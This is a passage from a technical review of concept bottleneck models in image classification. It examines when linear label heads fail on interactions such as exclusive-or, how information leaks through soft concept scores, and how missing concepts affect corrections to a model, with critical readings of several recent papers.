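The terms used in the literature make this difference easy to miss. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) defines an "interactive concept" as any set of input variables whose dividend exceeds a threshold. The set does not have to match a concept that people have, so a patch of fur and a patch of grass could together qualify. A count of interactive concepts therefore measures interactions between inputs, and gives little evidence of whether "striped" and "four-legged" interact.

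"Without labels" is just as ambiguous, since it can mean without class labels, without concept labels or without a list of candidate interactions. The method of Oikarinen and colleagues needs class labels but not concept labels, while the sparse autoencoder in *Discover-then-Name* needs neither. The motorbike analysis needs no list of interactions, but it does need annotated parts and the true class, whose log-odds it measures. A statistician who adds the product of two concepts to a linear label head because she suspects they interact is supplying a candidate interaction herself.

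## Label heads that only add, and label heads that can combine concepts

A linear label head, whose logits contain no interactions between concepts, is enough for many classes, but for others no choice of its weights gives the right answers, even if every concept score is correct.

### Rules that no weighted sum can follow

Exclusive-or is the smallest example. Suppose a class consists of the images that show exactly one of two concepts, A and B, that the four combinations are equally common, and that the concept predictor makes no mistakes. The head computes w₀ + w₁a + w₂b. Half of the images with A belong to the class, and so do half of the images without A, so any nonzero weight on A adds error. The same is true of B. This leaves only w₀, and the squared error is smallest when w₀ is the average of the four correct labels.

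| | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Best linear fit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Choosing other weights and answering "yes" above some threshold does not solve the problem, because an additive head always gets at least one of the four cases wrong. Its outputs for "A only" and "B only" have the same sum as its outputs for "neither" and "both", namely 2w₀ + w₁ + w₂. If the first two are both above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well.

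Rules of the form "exactly k of these n concepts" have the same problem whenever k lies between 1 and n − 1. For example, under the rule "exactly two of four field marks", a bird that has the first mark and lacks the second must have exactly one of the remaining two, which is exclusive-or again.

"At least k" is easier, because an additional mark never turns a "yes" into a "no". For "at least three of five", a head can give each mark a weight of 1 and use a constant of −2.5. The logit is then −0.5 for two marks and 0.5 for three. Multiplying the weights and the constant by 20 makes these logits −10 and 10, which correspond to probabilities within 0.0001 of 0 and 1. The two-of-three rule from the previous section is also a threshold rule. Its yes-or-no output has large Harsanyi dividends, but a head whose logit only adds can reproduce every answer. A model therefore may not need a head with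 interactions even when the rule's output has them.

### Squares, circles and real photographs

Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, compared a linear head with a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that had one hidden layer of 16 units. They used images of one to four shapes, each an orange or blue square or circle, and assumed a perfect concept predictor that outputs the shape and colour of every object. In the first task, the class consists of images with either an orange square or a blue circle. In the second, it consists of images with exactly one blue shape. They generated 5,000 examples and trained on 80% of them.

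| Task | Linear layer | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Orange square or blue circle | 76.6% | 95.3% |
| Exactly one blue shape | 67.7% | 98.2% |

The paper calls the first task exclusive-or, but the linear layer's accuracy suggests that images with both an orange square and a blue circle also belonged to the class. If every number of shapes, every shape and every colour is equally likely, 76.6% of images contain at least one of the two objects, so a layer that put every image in the class would match the linear layer's score. If images with both objects were excluded, the share would be only 56%. If they were included, the exclusive-or is between the shape and colour of each object, since a square counts only if it is orange and a circle only if it is blue, and a head that can only add up shape and colour gains nothing from them.

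The second task is an exactly-k rule, so no linear layer can solve it. But a linear layer could do better than the 67.7% result. Under the same assumptions, answering "yes" whenever an image has at most one blue shape would be right for 77% of images.

Turan and colleagues also give two everyday examples of relations that they think linear classifiers cannot represent. The first is an illness that requires three out of five symptoms. If this means at least three, the example is wrong, as the weights above show. It works only if a fourth symptom would rule the illness out. The second is crop yield as the product of rain and fertility. A linear head cannot reproduce a product of two graded quantities, although it could add their logarithms. If the concepts are simply "enough rain" and "fertile soil", their product means "both", which a linear head can represent with a threshold.

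The more informative evidence comes from training a linear and a nonlinear head on larger datasets, using the same concepts for both. CLEVR-Hans contains computer-generated scenes whose classes are combinations of objects, such as a small cube with a small metal sphere. COCOLogic uses real photographs, with classes that people defined by logical rules. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are ordinary collections of labelled photographs.

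| Dataset | Linear head | Nonlinear head |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 95.4% | 98.1% |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 89.1% | 97.8% |
| COCOLogic | 58.8% | 70.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.4% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet | 68.6% | 69.0% |

The nonlinear head helps most on datasets whose classes researchers built from rules, and hardly at all on ImageNet. The small difference on ImageNet may be slightly misleading, because the supplement's description of the linear model for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet includes a hidden layer of 512 units. Such a model is linear only if the hidden layer has no activation function.

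The method that gives the paper its name keeps a nonlinear head but restricts its input. A network called the prover picks a small set of concepts for each image (32 for photographs), and a second prover, used only in training, picks a set intended to mislead. The head, called the verifier, learns to classify correctly from the first set and to avoid wrong answers on the second, abstaining if necessary. The method reached 75.4% on COCOLogic, ahead of the other two models, but 67.0% on ImageNet, below the linear head. For photographs, it also used denser concept scores than the other models, so its lead on COCOLogic may not be due to the verifier alone. A user can see which concepts went into a prediction, but not how the verifier combined them.

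### When a linear head makes the concepts irrelevant

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a separate difficulty, which they call the linearity problem. It arises when the concept predictor is linear as well, as in the label-free method of Oikarinen and colleagues, where a linear layer turns the features of an existing network into concept scores. Write z for those features, W_c for the matrix that produces the concept scores, and W_f for the label head. The class logits are

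W_f (W_c z) = (W_f W_c) z = W z,

so the two layers amount to a single linear classifier on the features.

The choice of concepts may then make no difference to the predictions. Suppose there are two features, z₁ and z₂, and the best linear classifier computes z₁ − z₂. If the score for "crest" is z₁ + z₂ and the score for "red wing" is z₁, the head can recover this classifier with the weights −1 and 2. If the concepts are instead "edict", scored as z₁ + 2z₂, and "tribune", scored as z₂, the weights 1 and −3 also give z₁ − z₂. The predictions are the same, but the explanation now refers to Roman law. In general, a head can undo the choice of concepts if there are at least as many independent concept scores as features. With fewer concepts, the choice restricts the classifier.

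Tapli and colleagues tried this with Roman law terms from Wikipedia and with 2,500 random strings such as "hboxpfschan". Linear models exceeded 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes with either list. The scores for a meaningless string still carry information about the image, because a vision-language model such as CLIP assigns the string a different similarity to each image.

Their remedy, which is meant to make the choice of concepts matter, is a concept predictor with two linear layers and a ReLU between them, which replaces negative values with zero. The paper's abstract describes a nonlinear layer between the concepts and the classifier, but in the method the nonlinearity is inside the concept predictor. The label head remains linear, so it does not allow the concepts to interact.

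This lowered accuracy, so they added distillation, which trains the label head to imitate a linear classifier. That classifier works directly on the features and reaches 91.3% accuracy.

| Concept predictor | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Nonlinear | 82.3% | 85.6% |

Replacing the relevant concepts with random strings lowered the nonlinear model's accuracy by about 25 points. That is much better than no drop, but the model was still about 60% accurate, compared with 1% for guessing. The ReLU, which Tapli and colleagues argue prevents the matrices from merging, does so only for the first layer. The second layer of the concept predictor and the label head are both linear, so they still merge into one matrix that acts on the hidden units. The choice of concepts matters because training fits those hidden units to the concept scores. Tapli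 and colleagues acknowledge that their distilled models need further tests for leakage.

The same paper proposes a way for developers to check whether a list of concepts is relevant before training. For each image, the check turns the 100 highest concept scores into probabilities and computes their entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out. With a vision-language model called SAIL, the relevant concepts for the 100 ImageNet classes had an entropy of 3.66, compared with 4.50 for terms from Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. The check is much less reliable with CLIP. On the CUB bird photographs, the legal terms had an entropy of 4.42 and the birds' actual attributes 4.46, so the check would have ranked the legal terms as more relevant.

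### Too many pairs

The most direct way to let two concepts interact is to give the label head their product as an extra input. For two binary concepts a and b, this one product is enough to compute exclusive-or, because a + b − 2ab equals 0 when the concepts match and 1 when they differ.

A head that includes a product for every pair of concepts needs many weights. The 112 attributes in CUB form 112 × 111 / 2 = 6,216 pairs, and each pair needs a weight for each class. With 200 species, that makes 1,243,200 weights for pairs, compared with 22,400 for single attributes. Sets of three would add another 227,920 weights per species. Because Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same concept labels, a head that learns from those labels gets only 200 distinct inputs, which cannot determine 6,216 weights per species. A person could not read that many weights either. Heads that express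 interactions therefore either limit the combinations they can contain or do not list them.

Lin, Feragen and colleagues (2022), in *I saw, I conceived, I concluded*, compress all pairs into one number. Their model judges whether an ultrasound image of a pregnancy is a "standard plane", a view good enough for reliable measurements. It first outlines the organs and then predicts 27 concepts, eight of which are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the thigh bone fills more than half of the image. A small network gives each of these eight concepts a weight ωᵢ of zero or more. From the weights and the predicted probabilities ĉᵢ, the module computes

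c̄ = Σ ωᵢωⱼĉᵢĉⱼ / Σ ωᵢωⱼ, with both sums over all pairs i ≠ j.

c̄ is a weighted average of the products of pairs of concept probabilities. Suppose three concepts have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. If their weights are 1, 1 and 0, only the product of the first two counts, so c̄ is 0.72. If the weights are equal, c̄ is the average of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.24, which is 0.41. The label head receives the square root of c̄ along with the original concepts.

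A person can see from the weights which pairs contributed to c̄, but the weights only partly show how the concepts combine. The eight concepts form 28 pairs, but each of the four body parts has only two yes-or-no concepts, so in 24 of the pairs at least one concept does not apply to the image. The small network also recomputes the weights for every image from all eight probabilities, so other concepts can change the effect of a pair. Finally, the label head is an MLP with 1,024 hidden units, so it can form combinations that the weights do not show.

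Adding the module slightly raised both overall accuracy, from 88.2% to 88.6%, and average accuracy per class, from 65.1% to 66.5%. Both differences are within the variation between the ten random splits of the data. In another test, average accuracy per class rose from 59.2% to 68.6%. Lin and colleagues attribute this rise to the one added concept, but the weaker model also lacked the step that outlines the organs, and this step seems to account for most of the gain.

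### Heads that can form any combination

An MLP can learn interactions between concepts without being given a list of pairs. For concepts a and b scored 0 or 1, a hidden unit that computes h = max(0, a + b − 1) outputs 1 only if both are present, and a + b − 2h is then their exclusive-or. In a trained head with hundreds of hidden units, many units contribute to each interaction, so nobody can read it from the weights. But the head takes only concept scores as input, so an analyst can compute I directly for any pair. A computer can do this quickly for 6,216 pairs, although the result depends on the fixed values the analyst chooses for the other concepts.

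According to Knab and colleagues, researchers who want a more expressive head usually use an MLP, while heads based on logic or other explicit reasoning remain rare. But MLPs do not always improve accuracy. In *LogicCBMs*, Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues (2025) found that an MLP head was less accurate on birds than a linear one.

Vemuri and colleagues' LogicCBM inserts a layer of logic gates, each taking two concepts, between the concepts and a linear layer. There are 16 possible yes-or-no functions of two inputs, including "and", "or" and "implies", and each has a version for soft scores, such as a + b − 2ab for exclusive-or. The model learns a weight for each function, and the gate outputs the largest weighted result. The linear layer adds up the gates' outputs for each class. For example, an explanation for the grasshopper sparrow can include the condition that the bird has a grey primary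 colour or an olive belly, but not both.

The table shows validation accuracy, averaged over three runs. AwA2 is a set of animal photographs with annotated attributes.

| Head | CUB | AwA2 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 75.2% | 88.8% | 55.4% |
| MLP | 72.6% | 89.2% | 65.0% |
| Logic gates | 81.1% | 90.0% | 68.5% |

These gains do not show that the classes follow rules with interactions. In AwA2 and CIFAR-100, all images of a class have the same concept labels, so each class corresponds to one list of zeros and ones. A linear head can always pick out a single list. It gives each concept marked 1 a weight of 1 and each concept marked 0 a weight of −1, then subtracts the number of ones in the list. The result is 0 for an exact match and negative for any other list. If the concept scores were right, a linear head would therefore classify every image correctly, unless two classes had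 identical lists. The 13-point gain on CIFAR-100 must have another source, perhaps a better use of imperfect scores.

For CUB, Vemuri and colleagues describe the labels as varying between images, so the argument about lists does not apply. But when they trained LogicCBM directly on the true concept labels, its accuracy was 64%, compared with 81% when it predicted the concepts from photographs. Leakage is a likely reason the predicted concepts worked so much better than the true ones.

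LogicCBM can recover an interaction when one exists and there are few concepts to choose from. On synthetic data whose rule was exclusive-or, it found the rule and made no errors. It used 16 parameters, while an earlier rule-learning method used 180 and expressed the same rule as two alternatives joined by "or". LogicCBM also found the three-input version of the rule, with 48 parameters instead of 783.

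The rules warrant more caution on photographs. Vemuri and colleagues found that assigning concepts to gates at random worked as well as learning the pairs, so they did that. A pair that appears in an explanation is therefore one that was useful to the linear layer among the random pairs available. A gate's name can also be inaccurate. If a gate has learned a weight of 0.6 for exclusive-or and 0.4 for "and", its output is 0.6 when one concept is present and 0.4 when both are. Calling it "exclusive-or" wrongly suggests that the output is zero when both are present.

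Even a correctly named exclusive-or may be unnecessary. Vemuri and colleagues motivate their method with the example that arctic foxes have either white or brown fur. If no animal in the data has both, "or" and "exclusive-or" give the same answer for every image, and a linear head with a threshold can represent "or". Exclusive-or and its negation are the only two of the 16 Boolean functions of two concepts that such a head cannot represent. Testing whether the interaction is necessary would require images of animals with both kinds of fur.

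### Formulas and experts

*Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna et al., 2026) lets the user decide what kind of formula the label head may contain. The model has several formulas, called experts, and a selector that chooses among them based on the image. In the symbolic version, the user lists the permitted operations. The experiments used addition, subtraction and multiplication for classification, and also used functions such as logarithms and sines for predicting quantities.

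Training the symbolic version takes three steps. First, MLPs take the place of the formulas while the concept predictor and the selector learn, which also divides the training images into groups. Next, symbolic regression looks for a formula for each group by repeatedly altering and recombining candidates, favouring those that are accurate and short. Finally, the formulas replace the MLPs, and further training adjusts the formulas' constants. An interaction then appears as an explicit term, such as −2ab. A user who finds exponentials hard to interpret can repeat the search without them, and the concept predictor and the selector don't need retraining.

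De Santis and colleagues report that algebraic formulas outperform heads restricted to Boolean logic by up to 65% when there are many concepts, and that a suitable choice of experts can match the accuracy of a black-box model. How easily a person can interpret the result depends on the length and number of the formulas, since a product of two concepts is easy to follow but a sum of forty products is hardly easier than an MLP.

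The other version uses only linear experts, and its interactions are easier to overlook. Under the earlier rule, a brown bird belongs to a class if its beak is hooked, and any other bird belongs if it has a crest. Two linear experts can express this, one with a weight on the beak and one with a weight on the crest. Both formulas are easy to read, but neither has to include colour, which determines which formula applies. The selector chooses the formula based on the image rather than the concept scores, so if a user corrects the colour from "brown" to "white", the model will still use the formula for brown birds.

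The paper proves that enough linear experts can approximate any continuous function, but the number required may be very large. For a smooth function of n concepts, its error bound is proportional to M^(−2/n), where M is the number of experts. Halving the bound takes twice as many experts with two concepts, but 2⁵⁶ times as many (about 7 × 10¹⁶) with 112. Many real tasks will need far fewer experts than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a small number will be enough.

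### The case for adding

Linear heads have advantages that all these alternatives at least partly lose. In the label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues, a person can read everything the head does for a class from a few dozen weights, and a user who corrects a concept score can calculate in advance how much the logit will change. If concepts interact, that calculation also requires the scores of the other concepts.

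A linear head can also handle an interaction if one of the concepts in its list already expresses that interaction. Turan and colleagues concede that any task becomes linear with the right concepts; adding "exactly one blue object" to the list, for example, makes their counting task trivial. But they object that such concepts are harder to detect, lose their meaning as they become more specific, and rarely help with other tasks.

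The objection is convincing for "exactly one blue object", but many ordinary concepts are also composites. "Black wing" combines a colour with a body part. A head that received only "black" and "wing" as separate concepts could not distinguish a bird with black wings and a white tail from one with white wings and a black tail. The people who designed the CUB attributes combined such concepts by hand, and GPT-3 also combines them when it generates "a yellow beak". With a vocabulary of 10,000 concepts, as in the ImageNet experiment by Turan and colleagues, a nonlinear head may add little.

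But a composite concept such as "black wing" only moves the interaction from the label head into the concept predictor, where it is much harder to inspect. A person or language model must also have thought of the combination beforehand, because a linear head can use "black wing" once it is on the list but cannot reveal that colour and body part needed combining.

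## Leakage and missing concepts

The name "black wing" at least shows that the concept combines two properties. Soft scores can encode an interaction that the concept names don't show, because each name refers to only one property.

### An interaction that the label head does not show

Suppose again that a class follows the exclusive-or of two concepts. No linear head can compute this from correct hard scores. The table gives invented soft scores for the four combinations of the concepts.

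| True concepts | First score | Second score | Sum | In the class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | No |
| 0, 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | Yes |
| 1, 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | Yes |
| 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | No |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept predictor makes no mistakes. A head that adds the two scores and predicts the class when the sum is above 1.25 also makes no mistakes. Both of its weights are 1, so its explanations suggest that each concept counts in favour of the class regardless of the other.

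The interaction is in the concept predictor. Adding the first concept raises the first score by 0.8 (from 0.1 to 0.9) when the second concept is absent, but by only 0.2 (from 0.4 to 0.6) when it is present. I is therefore −0.6 for the first score, and it is the same for the second. For their sum, I is −1.2 when computed from the true concepts but 0 when computed from the scores that the label head receives, so a test of the head alone would find an additive model.

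The problem appears when a person corrects the concept scores. If an image has both concepts, the corrected scores add up to 2 and the model wrongly answers "yes". If it has only one, they add up to 1 and the model wrongly answers "no". The model is therefore wrong in three of the four cases when it has perfect information about the concepts. The order of corrections also matters. In the second row of the table, changing 0.9 to 1 leaves the answer right, but then changing 0.4 to 0 makes it wrong.

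*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrated leakage on synthetic data whose concepts carry no information about the class. A model with soft scores still classified accurately, but accuracy fell to about 0.5 with hard scores, as expected when the concepts are uninformative.

### Measuring leakage

Researchers define leakage using mutual information, I(A; B), which is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. In task leakage, a concept's score carries more information about the class than the concept's true label does. In inter-concept leakage, the score carries more information about another concept than the true label does.

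The example has both kinds of leakage. If the four combinations are equally common, the first concept's true label gives 0 bits of information about either the class or the second concept. The first concept's score takes a different value in each row, so it determines both, giving 1 bit about each.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) instead defines leakage as the information that the soft scores add about the class once all the hard concepts are known. In the example, the two hard concepts already determine the class, so this measure is zero and misses the leakage. It detects leakage when the soft scores make up for missing concepts, but not when they make up for a label head that cannot combine the concepts it has.

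Completeness is the degree to which a set of concepts is sufficient to reproduce the prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga applies the idea to the true class and calls a set complete if I(Y; X | C) is close to zero, meaning that the image X adds almost no information about the class Y once the concepts C are known. The two concepts in the example are complete in this sense, so completeness does not rule out leakage.

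### Why predicting a concept is not a bottleneck

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. A CBM's concept loss trains each score zⱼ to predict its concept cⱼ, which amounts to maximising the mutual information I(zⱼ; cⱼ), but it does not penalise other information in zⱼ. The loss therefore makes the score statistically sufficient for the concept but not minimal. In principle, a single score could encode the whole image in its later decimal places and still predict its concept perfectly.

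To reduce leakage, the Minimal CBM also minimises I(zⱼ; x | cⱼ), the information about the image x that remains in the score zⱼ once the concept cⱼ is known. This quantity is hard to compute, so the model includes a small component that predicts the score from the concept label. The better this prediction, the less information the score can contain beyond the concept. Under the paper's assumptions, the extra loss is the squared distance between the score and a fixed target, which for yes-or-no concepts is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. A factor γ sets the weight of this loss, and random noise in the scores obscures small differences.

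In the exclusive-or example, this loss would pull 0.9 and 0.6 towards the same value, because the first concept is present in both cases. If the loss fully succeeded, each score would depend only on its own concept, and a linear head could no longer conceal an interaction. The model would then be unable to compute exclusive-or, which would lower its accuracy.

To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties off the concept list, then measured how much the scores reduced uncertainty about these properties beyond the reduction from the concept labels alone. MPI3D and Shapes3D are built from a few controlled factors, such as shape and colour, and the other three datasets contain photographs. The Minimal CBM in the table uses the highest γ.

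| Dataset | Uncertainty removed, CBM | Uncertainty removed, Minimal CBM | Accuracy, CBM | Accuracy, Minimal CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The accuracy in the top two rows is the most striking result. The task was to recognise an object's shape from concepts that hardly predict it. The ordinary CBM got every concept and almost every shape right, so most of its class accuracy must have come from leakage. Neither its concept accuracy nor its class accuracy showed this.

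The results for photographs are much weaker. On CIFAR-10 the method removed almost none of the extra information, and on CUB the reduction was about as large as the reported margins of error. The paper concludes that Minimal CBMs "effectively eliminate" such information, but says that complete removal remains difficult on datasets with highly varied images.

A low value on this measure does not rule out leakage either. With a low γ on Shapes3D, the scores removed only 2.5% of the uncertainty about the unlisted properties, but the model still recognised every shape. The unlisted properties were the colours of the floor and wall, so the measure did not detect that information about shape was leaking.

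Almudévar and colleagues argue that the loss of accuracy shows that the model relies less on information outside the concepts, and so is not a defect. Their argument is fair if the aim is a faithful explanation. They also found that correcting many concepts sometimes made ordinary CBMs less accurate, whereas Minimal CBMs with a low or medium γ gained the most from corrections.

### A partner nobody named

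*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) describes incomplete concept sets as cases where the class depends on known and unknown concepts, but the training data contain only images, known concepts and classes. For example, a class might require a listed concept c₁ and an unlisted property u.

Suppose the output is 1 when c₁ and u are both present and 0 otherwise. Switching c₁ on then changes the output by 1 in images with u and by 0 in images without it. If half of the images have u, the average effect is 0.5, which is not the effect in any image. The interaction between c₁ and u is 1, but nobody can compute it from a concept list that lacks u.

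A CBM whose only input is a hard score for c₁ gives the same output for every image with c₁, so it cannot reveal the variation among them. The only sign of that variation is that the CBM misclassifies half of those images, whichever answer it gives. A network that is not restricted to the listed concepts can reveal more, because it may have learned to detect u from the pixels.

An analyst can collect images that agree on every listed concept, switch c₁ on in each by moving the activations along the concept's direction, and record how the output changes. If the listed concepts were all that mattered to the network, the change would be the same for every image. If the change is near 1 for some images and near 0 for others, something outside the list probably alters the effect of c₁. Comparing the two sets may show what it is. For example, the images with a large change might all show brown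 birds.

The images must agree on the listed concepts, because otherwise the variation could come from an interaction with one of those. It can also come from differences of degree, such as a more or less hooked beak, from a direction that represents the concept poorly, or from the curve that turns logits into probabilities. Variation is therefore a reason to look for a missing concept, but it does not prove that there is one. (A missing concept can also make two listed concepts appear to interact when they do not.)

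A lack of variation does not prove completeness either, since u may be present in every image examined. The TCAV score of Kim and colleagues has this weakness because it covers only images of the class in question. Here all of those images contain u, so the derivative would be positive for all of them and the score would be 1.

### Concept frustration

In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for missing concepts by examining the relations between known ones. They illustrate the idea with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and describes every position by its distances from the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other, but a traveller who descends below the surface gets closer to both. Depth, the concept the traveller lacks, is negatively related to both distances, so one would expect the distances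 to be positively related to each other, but they are negatively related. Parisini and colleagues call such a contradiction frustration, a term from the physics of magnetic systems.

To detect it, they compare three models trained on the same activations. A CBM supplies a direction q for each known concept. A sparse autoencoder supplies many directions d that it finds without labels. A small neural network predicts the class directly, and its gradient g on an image shows how its logit responds to changes in the activations. The product g · q is then the same directional derivative that TCAV uses. Parisini and colleagues compare two directions by computing

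⟨q, d⟩ = average of p(1 − p)(g · q)(g · d),

where p is the network's predicted probability. They average over images for which p is between 0.2 and 0.8, and rescale the result to lie between −1 and 1. It is positive if the two directions tend to push the logit the same way.

Write Z for the similarity between two known concepts, and S₁ and S₂ for their similarities to a discovered direction. The three are frustrated if

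sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁S₂).

For example, if Z is −0.6, S₁ is −0.5 and S₂ is −0.4, the product S₁S₂ is 0.2, so its sign differs from that of Z. A pair's frustration is the largest absolute value of S₁S₂ among all directions that frustrate it, or 0 if there are none. The score for a list of concepts is the average frustration of its pairs.

Frustration can appear only if the direction of the gradient differs between images. On any single image, the three signs always agree, because multiplying (g · q₁)(g · q₂) by (g · d)² does not change its sign. If the network's logit is linear in the activations, the gradient is the same for every image, so the score is zero however many concepts are missing.

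The first experiment simulated the traveller's world, where the task was to predict whether a treasure lay within a certain radius and depth was the unknown concept. Over 50 simulations of each geometry, the average score was 0.198 on the round Earth and 0.126 on the flat one, a statistically significant difference. A version of the score that ignored the task did not distinguish the two geometries. Depth is unrelated to the two distances on the flat Earth, yet the score there was still well above zero, so a score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Parisini and colleagues also chose the range of 0.2 to 0.8 because it produced the largest difference between the two geometries.

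The second experiment used 600 synthetic datasets in which the unknown concepts were independent of the known ones, consistent with the relations between them, or in conflict with those relations.

| Unknown concepts | Frustration score | CBM accuracy | Ordinary network accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.016 | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| Consistent | 0.028 | 71.8% | 93.6% |
| Conflicting | 0.037 | 69.9% | 93.6% |

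The score is highest when the unknown concepts conflict with the known ones, but it also rises when they are consistent. A raised score may therefore mean only that a missing concept is correlated with those on the list. The scores are also very small. In these datasets the activations are a linear mixture of the concepts plus noise, and the class depends on whether a noisy weighted sum of the concepts is above zero. For an ideal classifier, the gradient would point in the same direction on every image, and the score would be zero in all three conditions. The differences in the table must therefore arise because the trained networks depart from this ideal.

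Parisini and colleagues also derive the best accuracy that the known concepts allow in such data,

accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) arctan √(K/U),

where K is the variance in the weighted sum that the known concepts explain and U is the variance they leave unexplained. If the two are equal, the accuracy is 75%. Correlation with unknown concepts can raise K, because the known concepts then carry some of the missing signal. It can also lower K if the two signals oppose each other, which is how frustration would do harm. But this opposing term did not differ significantly between the consistent and conflicting datasets (p = 0.74), and the trained CBMs lost accuracy in both. Their errors in predicting the concepts were also about 20 to 30 times as large as with independent concepts, so difficulties in training may explain much of the loss.

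The test on photographs used 887 images of gulls and terns from CUB. One CBM had the concepts "white upperparts" and "gull-like shape", and another also had "solid wing pattern", which conflicts with the relation between the first two. Adding it lowered the frustration of the original pair from 0.068 to 0.006 (p = 0.0488 over ten overlapping training sets). Accuracy rose from 63.9% to 75.5%, but the increase was not statistically significant. The researchers had picked the missing concept beforehand, so the result does not show that someone using the frustration score would have found it. A comparison with a third concept that causes no conflict would help show whether the kind of concept mattered.

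The method also assumes that concepts correspond to directions in the activations, and that the sparse autoencoder has found a direction related to the missing concept. It looks for contradictions within pairs, so it gives no score when only c₁ is on the list. A high score does not show that the missing concept interacts with a known one, because the classes in the synthetic data came from weighted sums without interactions.

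### What the remedies cost

Hard scores are the most direct remedy for leakage, but they usually lower accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues tested two hard-score models that also account for relations between concepts. On CUB, these reached 75.5% and 73.5%, against 77.6% for the ordinary CBM. On CIFAR-10, they reached 68.9% and 62.3%, against 73.8%. On AwA2, one of them slightly outperformed the ordinary model.

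Part of this loss comes from discarding real uncertainty about the concepts rather than from removing leakage. A score of 0.6 may encode other information, but it may also reflect doubt about a blurred photograph, and rounding it to 1 discards both. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* recovered some accuracy on synthetic data with ambiguous concepts by estimating the uncertainty of the hard predictions. Hard scores can still leak information through concepts that are irrelevant to the class, according to *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024).

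If concepts are missing from the list, a developer can add more. Knab and colleagues note that a larger vocabulary or a more complex label head can recover accuracy but makes the model harder to read. A larger vocabulary also allows more leakage, as Tapli and colleagues showed in experiments with thousands of random strings. Higher accuracy after adding concepts therefore does not prove that the added concepts were the missing ones.

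The remaining option is to pass the missing information through a separate channel. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that in 2022 Havasi and colleagues kept hard scores, added a side channel for information outside the concepts, and let the concept predictions depend on one another. Later designs, including Residual Stochastic CBMs, also use a residual channel to pass unlabelled numbers to the label head along with the concept scores.

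Such a channel can make interventions ineffective, depending on what it carries. If the class requires both c₁ and u, and the channel carries u, the head can add the two values and predict the class when the sum exceeds 1.5. Correcting c₁ then changes the prediction only in images with u, as it should. But the concept predictor might instead send the product c₁u through the channel. The head could then ignore c₁, and correcting c₁ would have no effect.

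Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage can be benign if the channel carries all the class information that the concepts lack, and the information that belongs to a concept stays in the score that a person would change. To encourage this, he adds a loss that penalizes wrong classifications made after all concept scores are set to their true values. On a version of CUB with only 22 concepts, a model with 500 residual units reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a CBM trained independently to avoid leakage. Both models predicted the concepts about equally well. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights were the same in both models, close to the 4.5 shared by two training runs of the CBM without a channel.

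He concludes that it is unclear in what sense the leaky model is less interpretable. The comparison of weights is good evidence that both models treat the 22 named concepts similarly, but it does not measure the combined contribution of the 500 unnamed units, which presumably account for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list of concepts. An incomplete list cannot fully explain the class, but hard concept scores do fully explain the prediction of a model that uses nothing else, even if that prediction is often wrong.

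Verghese and colleagues challenge the idea of benign leakage more directly. They prove that correcting a concept can increase the expected squared error by any amount, even if the second condition holds exactly and the first holds as closely as one likes. The correction changes the concept score but not the residual channel, and the label head may predict poorly from the new combination. Espinosa Zarlenga had already cautioned that no property of the scores alone guarantees useful corrections, because the label head matters too. The theorem therefore supports his caveat as much as it undermines his proposal.

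In their experiments on CUB, they trained models on 80 different lists of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss, correcting all 50 concepts slightly improved the predictions on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the model did worse at some point than before any corrections. Adding a penalty for corrections that make the prediction worse reduced this to 51.4%, with almost no drop in accuracy. These setbacks were small, with the largest increase in the loss averaging 0.0054 without the penalty and 0.0004 with it. Without the extra loss or the penalty, corrections did more harm when the list left more of the class unexplained.

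## Dependence between concepts and what it does to interventions

Corrections can have too little effect even in a model without a residual channel. Suppose a CBM gives a yellow warbler low scores for both "mostly yellow" and "yellow crown", and a user corrects "mostly yellow". Yellow warblers are yellow all over, so a yellow crown is now more likely too. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to point out that an ordinary CBM leaves the crown's score unchanged. This is because an intervention reruns only the label head and, as *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) notes, the concept predictor estimates each concept from the image independently of the others.

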